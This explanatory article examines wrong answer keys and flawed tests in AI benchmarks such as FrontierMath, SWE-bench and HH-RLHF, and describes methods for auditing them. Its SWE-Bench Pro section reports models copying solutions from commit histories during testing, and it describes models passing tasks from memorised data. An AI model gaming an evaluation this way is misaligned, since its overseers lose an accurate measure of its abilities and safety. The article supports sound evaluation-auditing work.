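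Errors were about as common in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, as in the rest (38% against 43%). But Epoch AI removed seven of the 50 Tier 4 problems and only five of the other 300, perhaps because very hard problems are hard to repair.

The first estimate of the error rate, 5%, came from a random sample, so the reviewers had not picked unusually clean problems. Problems added since 2024 may be worse, but that can hardly explain an eightfold increase to 42%. More likely, the second reviewers missed most of the errors, which random sampling cannot correct for.

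Low scores also made the errors easy to overlook. FrontierMath's builders designed the answers to give a guess less than a 1% chance of being right, so a model should almost never match a wrong key by accident. By the score formula, errors then lower a model's score by roughly the error rate times its accuracy on the sound problems. In 2024 the best models solved under 2%, so even a 42% error rate lowered their scores by less than 2 points. A model that could solve 90% would lose about 38 points. If the right answer had been marked wrong on all 147 affected problems, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58%.

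Such errors barely affect the ranking, because a model rarely gives the same wrong answer as the key unless it was trained on the keys. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and owns 300 of its questions. According to Epoch AI's conflict of interest statement, OpenAI has the problems and their solutions, except for 50 randomly chosen solutions that Epoch AI withheld. This access does not show that OpenAI trained on them, but the wrong keys offer a way to check. A model that repeatedly gives the same long, incorrect number as the key was probably trained on it, unless it makes the same mistake as the problem's author.

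### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench measures programming, and its answer keys are software tests. Each task comes from an open-source project on GitHub, where someone reported a problem and a developer later fixed it. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix. Without seeing the tests, it has to change the code so that it passes both the tests that came with the developer's fix and older tests that check whether everything else still works.

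Those tests were written for one particular fix, and they can fail other fixes that work equally well. OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the company kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

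OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any flaws they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% rate can't be generalized to the other 362 tasks, because the audit covered the tasks most likely to be flawed. The others may well contain flaws too, so 16% is a minimum. If no model could pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models were already within three points of that.

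One of the flawed tasks comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user complained that pyreverse, the part of pylint that draws diagrams of a program, ignored type hints, which are notes in the code stating what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by that name, which doesn't appear in the complaint. A model can make pyreverse read type hints correctly and still fail, because Python stops with an import error before it checks any diagrams.

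About 49 of the 138 tasks have overly strict tests like this one. In another 26, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. For example, a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes one bug in a function that finds roots, but its tests come from a fix for three bugs. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

### How contamination hides errors

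Some models passed these tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, or 6% of the benchmark, that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one task from Django, a web framework, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Its training data had evidently contained information about later versions of Django, which supplied the missing requirement.

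Contamination therefore distorts audits as well as scores. Auditors who check only the tasks a model fails will miss flawed tasks that it passed from memory, so the benchmark will seem cleaner the more the model has memorized. Auditors could reduce this problem by also checking a random sample of the tasks that models pass.

To see how far the exposure went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task. Each model reproduced the developer's fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5 could see the fix and might have revealed it, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks. The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores.

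### SWE-Bench Pro, where errors run both ways

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark from Scale AI with longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too and withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

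In the audit described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and the models' attempts. Two separate reviews then examined those tasks. In one, AI agents ran the code and investigated each task several times before a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and they found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. The engineers formed their own view before seeing the filter's analysis, which should have limited its influence. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts exclude any broken tasks it missed.

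Some of the broken tasks are too easy because their tests barely check the requested feature, so an incomplete solution passes. This was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review. Since strict tests lower scores and weak tests raise them, readers can't tell from the error rate alone whether the 80.3% score is too low or too high.

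The model with the top score, 80.3%, must have passed many of the broken tasks. It failed 144 of the 731 tasks, so even if all 144 were broken, it passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks that the agent review found, or 105 of the 249 that the engineers found. Weak tests cannot explain all of these passes, because they were the main fault in only about 69 of the engineers' 249 tasks. At least 36 of the passes were therefore on tasks with some other main fault, such as a strict test or a missing requirement.

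The model may have guessed what the tests required, remembered it, or looked it up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record every past change to the code. Like contamination, copying during the test inflates a model's score.

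With 30% of tasks broken, a score of 80.3% could mean that the model solved anywhere from 72% of the sound tasks, if it passed every broken one, to all of them, if it passed about a third of the broken ones. The ranking is also less reliable than on FrontierMath, because models can differ in how often they pass broken tasks. A model that is two percentage points less accurate on the sound tasks can match another by passing five points more of the broken ones, and it might manage that by having memorized more old GitHub code.

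## How to check a benchmark before accepting a capability or safety claim

The simplest check is to have experts work out the answers to a random sample of items. They should answer before seeing the key and never see the models' answers, because reviewers tend to accept an answer they are shown.

If the experts find 6 wrong keys in 100 random items, the best estimate of the error rate is 6%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13% (a 95% interval). With 24 wrong keys in 400 items, the range narrows to about 4% to 9%. A benchmark can still contain errors when the sample has none. If 3% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, about one in twenty random samples of 100 items will contain no errors (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So when a sample has no errors, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 3 divided by the number of items checked, which is 3% for 100 items.

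These ranges do not allow for errors the experts overlook, as FrontierMath's early reviewers probably did. The organizers can estimate how many errors the experts miss by including items whose answer keys they have deliberately changed. If the experts catch 15 of 20 planted errors, they probably miss about a quarter of the real ones too, so an observed error rate of 6% suggests a true rate of about 8%. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so even the adjusted figure could be too low.

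### Checking only the failures

A reviewer who wants to find label errors quickly, and doesn't need to estimate how common they are, can find more by checking the items a model was marked wrong on than by checking a random sample. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 50 of them with wrong answer keys, and a model correctly answers 90% of the other 950. On the 50 items with wrong keys, it matches the key on 10 and gives the right answer on 40. The model is then marked wrong on 135 items, 95 with correct keys and 40 with wrong ones. Checking all 135 finds 40 label errors, while a random sample of the same size would find about seven.

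But 40 out of 135 is 30%, six times the true label error rate. The check also misses the 10 wrong keys that raised the model's score. Correcting only the 40 errors raises the model's accuracy from 86.5% to 90.5%, but correcting all 50 gives 89.5%, so the partial correction overstates accuracy by one percentage point.

Checking a random sample of the passes as well gives a fair estimate. If a model fails F of N items and passes P, and reviewers find flaws in a share f of the failures and p of the sampled passes, then

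error rate = (F × f + P × p) / N

In the example, finding one wrong key in 100 sampled passes gives an estimated overall error rate of 4.9%. But the sample might have found so few by chance. If the true share of wrong keys among the passes is above 5%, the overall rate would be near 9%.

### Comparing strong and weak models

Psychologists built item response theory to analyze patterns of right and wrong answers in human exams. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied it to 114 models and seven benchmarks. They used a standard formula for the chance that a model's answer matches the key:

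P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A very weak model matches the answer key with probability c, and a very strong one with probability d.

On a sound item, stronger models match the answer key more often. When the key is wrong, they tend to choose the correct answer and so match the key less often than weak models that are guessing. Land and Bikel looked for this reversal in two stages. They first estimated each model's ability from 16,300 items on which models that scored well on similar items also tended to match the key. They then held those abilities fixed and fitted two curves to each item, one rising from c to 1 as ability increased (d = 1) and the other falling from c to 0 (d = 0). They flagged an item if the falling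 curve fitted the models' answers better, and ranked the flagged items by how much better it fitted, with the largest difference first.

This check flagged 874 of 19,164 items. One of them compares two replies about Japanese business etiquette. The reply that the answer key marks as better claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings, while the rejected reply covers hierarchy, formal titles and punctuality.

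Of the top 200 flagged items, 95% had wrong answer keys, but GPT-5.4 made those judgments, based on assessments from several other strong models. The 95% also leaves out items that GPT-5.4 classified as a matter of taste. If those items count as flawed, 81% of all 874 flags were correct. About 3% of the unflagged items, or roughly 550, were also flawed, so the method found only a little over half of the flawed items.

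Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the answer key is much simpler than item response theory and did nearly as well, with 91.5% precision in the top 200. Item response theory also needs many models. Its precision in the top 100 fell from 98% with the full panel to 85% with 15 models and 71% with seven. Counting disagreements among seven models reached 75%.

In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) flagged items on which success was not positively correlated with success on other items. Experts checked 50 flagged items in each of nine benchmarks and confirmed that up to 84% were flawed. The researchers report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, after the flawed questions were revised.

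In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported serious issues in 25.7% of the tasks. People who reviewed 56 of these findings fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%.

Models that audit a benchmark may make the same mistakes as the models it scores. Land and Bikel got the same precision after removing GPT-5.4 from their panel, but the remaining models could still share its biases. One part of RM-Bench, a test of how well models judge replies, pairs a short correct reply with a long, detailed one containing factual errors that the builders planted. The method flagged 32% of these pairs. Land and Bikel attribute this to how the pairs were built, since forcing a reply to be short can do more harm than planting an error. But the same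 pattern would appear if strong models favored detailed replies and missed the errors. Only a person reading the pairs can tell which explanation is right, and changing the answer keys without that check would reward every model with the same bias.

### When the claim is about safety

Wrong answer keys usually lower a model's score, which makes the model look safer on a test of dangerous capabilities. Suppose a developer plans to add safeguards once a model reaches 80% on a test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons. If 15% of the keys are wrong, a model that never matches a wrong key and answers 85% of the other questions correctly will score only 72%, and the developer will release it without the safeguards.

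Faults in the scoring software can do far more damage. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, including SecEval. SecEval limited answers to five tokens (words or pieces of words), but the service that ran GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%, and only because letters in the error messages happened to match the answer key. With the limit raised to 16, it scored 81.4%.

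The same audit also searched for wrong answer keys. The team flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the key. An automated checker that searched for evidence reviewed 998 of these and confirmed 238 errors, or 23.8%. Berriche and colleagues stress that the 23.8% is the precision of their flags, not the benchmarks' error rate. The confirmed errors make up 0.5% of the 48,662 questions in the eight benchmarks, which is a lower bound on the error rate.

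In tests of behavior, a wrong label can reward the worse answer. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which developers use to train and test models, contains conversations in which people chose the better of two replies from an AI assistant. In one, a user who has had a few drinks asks about driving home and says "I think I am finez." One reply advises against driving if the user feels drunk and offers to call an Uber. The other suggests trying to drive as a test. The annotator chose the second, so a model that picks the safer reply is marked wrong.

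In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Song, Watson and colleagues audited the 8,552 pairs of replies in HH-RLHF's test split. They measured how much probability a small model gave to the human's choice, first with no example and then with each of 15 similar pairs as an example. They flagged the 450 pairs where the examples changed that probability most unusually, in either direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most, and judged whether either label was wrong.

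Gemini confirmed 191 errors. When the team added Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, at least two of the three models agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on 38. These counts equal 2.2%, 1.4% and 0.4% of the test split, but they don't measure its error rate, because the models checked only the flagged pairs and their neighbors. Gemini found errors in 31.5% of the flagged pairs. The flags' precision can't be calculated as 191 out of 450, because some of the 191 errors were in the neighbors.

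The most useful figure for estimating the error rate is from a control group of randomly chosen pairs, of which Gemini also faulted 18.4%. If requiring more models to agree reduced that figure in the same proportion as it reduced the 191, the error rate would be about 11% with two models and 4% with all three. The range is wide, and no people checked the models' verdicts.

The three models the team tested disagreed with the human label on about 37% of all pairs, but on 73% to 83% of the 191 errors. This supports the corrections, although models judging other models may simply share preferences. Correcting the 191 errors raised one trained model's accuracy from 68.5% to 69.2%. Song and colleagues had trained four versions of that model on different versions of the training data, and the corrections did not change how the four ranked.

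Safety tests also did worst in Wang and colleagues' much broader audit. Their agent reported serious issues in 42.2% of 3,900 tasks from 22 safety and alignment benchmarks, compared with 13.2% in mathematics. If the agent's safety findings are as reliable as the ones people reviewed, roughly 31% of the safety tasks have a real and serious flaw, but this estimate is rough because the reviewed findings came from a different selection of benchmarks. About half of the problems in safety tests concerned grading, including AI judges that scored replies unreliably. Land and Bikel flagged only 4% to 7% of the items in the safety sections they examined, but their method looks mainly for answer keys that strong models reject, a much narrower kind of flaw.

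A model can score better on a safety question because it misunderstood the prompt. One question in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, is meant to test whether a model will write a negative stereotype. The prompt, written in heavy Australian slang, asks for a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur" as a character in a graphic novel. According to Truong and colleagues, models that did not realize "bird" meant a woman, and wrote about actual birds, scored better.

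In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are a developer's arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The company relies on evaluation results when deciding whether to release a model.

### When noisy labels are good enough

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) makes a serious argument against putting so much effort into clean answer keys. It examines how best to use a fixed number of labels to find the better of two models, on questions with two possible answers. The usual practice is to collect several labels for each item and take the majority, but the paper proves that labeling more items once each is better when the total number of labels is large enough. A numerical search over nearly five billion combinations of settings found the same for small totals.

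The reason is easiest to see with three labels per item. Suppose each label is right with probability q, and the better model is truly ahead by ε. If label errors are random, its expected lead on the test is

(2q − 1) × ε

If each label is correct with probability q = 0.8, a true lead of 5 points shrinks to 3. A majority vote of three labels is correct 89.6% of the time, which raises the lead to about 4 points. Voting multiplies the lead by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 1.5. Using the same number of labels on three times as many items, with one label each, divides the random error by √3, or about 1.73, so adding items helps more than voting.

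The result assumes that every label is more likely to be right than wrong, and that the errors do not systematically favor the worse model. Suppose only the better model is right on 6% of items and only the worse model on 4%, and each wrong label credits the model that was wrong. If the labels are right 70% of the time on the first group and 90% on the second, the better model has a net gain of 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 points and the worse one 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The worse model is then expected to score 0.8 points higher, and adding more such items makes it more certain to rank first.

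Some errors in real benchmarks favor particular models. One automatic grader for GSM8K accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", which penalizes models that usually write out the cents. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to score replies, agreed with 78% of the flagged answer keys on benchmarks that test this skill, while similar models agreed with 38%. Its developers may have trained it on the same data or tuned it to these benchmarks.

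The result also fails when new items are expensive. Writing another FrontierMath problem can cost far more than having somebody check an existing answer.

Hardt's case for rankings rests on an experiment as well as this theorem. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes ImageNot, a dataset that researchers filled with noisy material from the web to make it as different from ImageNet as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, although scores generally do not carry over between datasets. This is good evidence that rankings of model designs can hold despite noise. It is weaker evidence about finished models that have trained on different data, some of which may include the test. Hardt thinks today's benchmarks are fundamentally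 broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

Many safety claims depend on a model's actual score rather than its ranking. A developer who needs to know whether a model exceeds 90% on a test of dangerous knowledge learns little from knowing that it beats last year's model. Adding more items to the test does not remove the error that wrong labels introduce into the score. If 10% of the labels on a two-answer test are wrong at random, a model that is right 95% of the time will score about 86%, however long the test is.

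### What benchmark builders disclose

Outsiders often cannot tell how a score was produced. Berriche and colleagues looked for nine settings in each of eight benchmarks, such as the prompt, the length limit and the treatment of unreadable answers. They could not reproduce 44 of the 72 settings from the documentation alone. They recommend that benchmark builders publish these settings and the share of invalid responses, and that someone regularly check the answer keys against authoritative sources and report the remaining uncertainty.

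Truong and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders look for flawed items before release, using answers from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organizations, and add new models every quarter. Land and Bikel advise rechecking any labels copied from older datasets. Their method needs only a record of which models got which items right, so others can audit a benchmark if its builders publish item-level results.

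Some maintainers already repair their benchmarks in public. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, which tests how well AI agents use a computer's command line, proposed fixes to 22 tasks. Wang and colleagues' agent independently found 14 of the 21 defects behind the main fixes. Peer review probably catches fewer of these problems, since many of the benchmarks in their audit came from papers accepted to the 2025 datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

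Even when people have "verified" a benchmark, readers need to know how many items the reviewers checked, how they chose them, whether they could see the answer key or the models' answers, and how many flaws of each kind they found. People verified the RM-Bench pairs with planted errors, and Land and Bikel's method still flagged almost a third of them. A benchmark's documentation or a developer's safety report could describe the review in a few lines.
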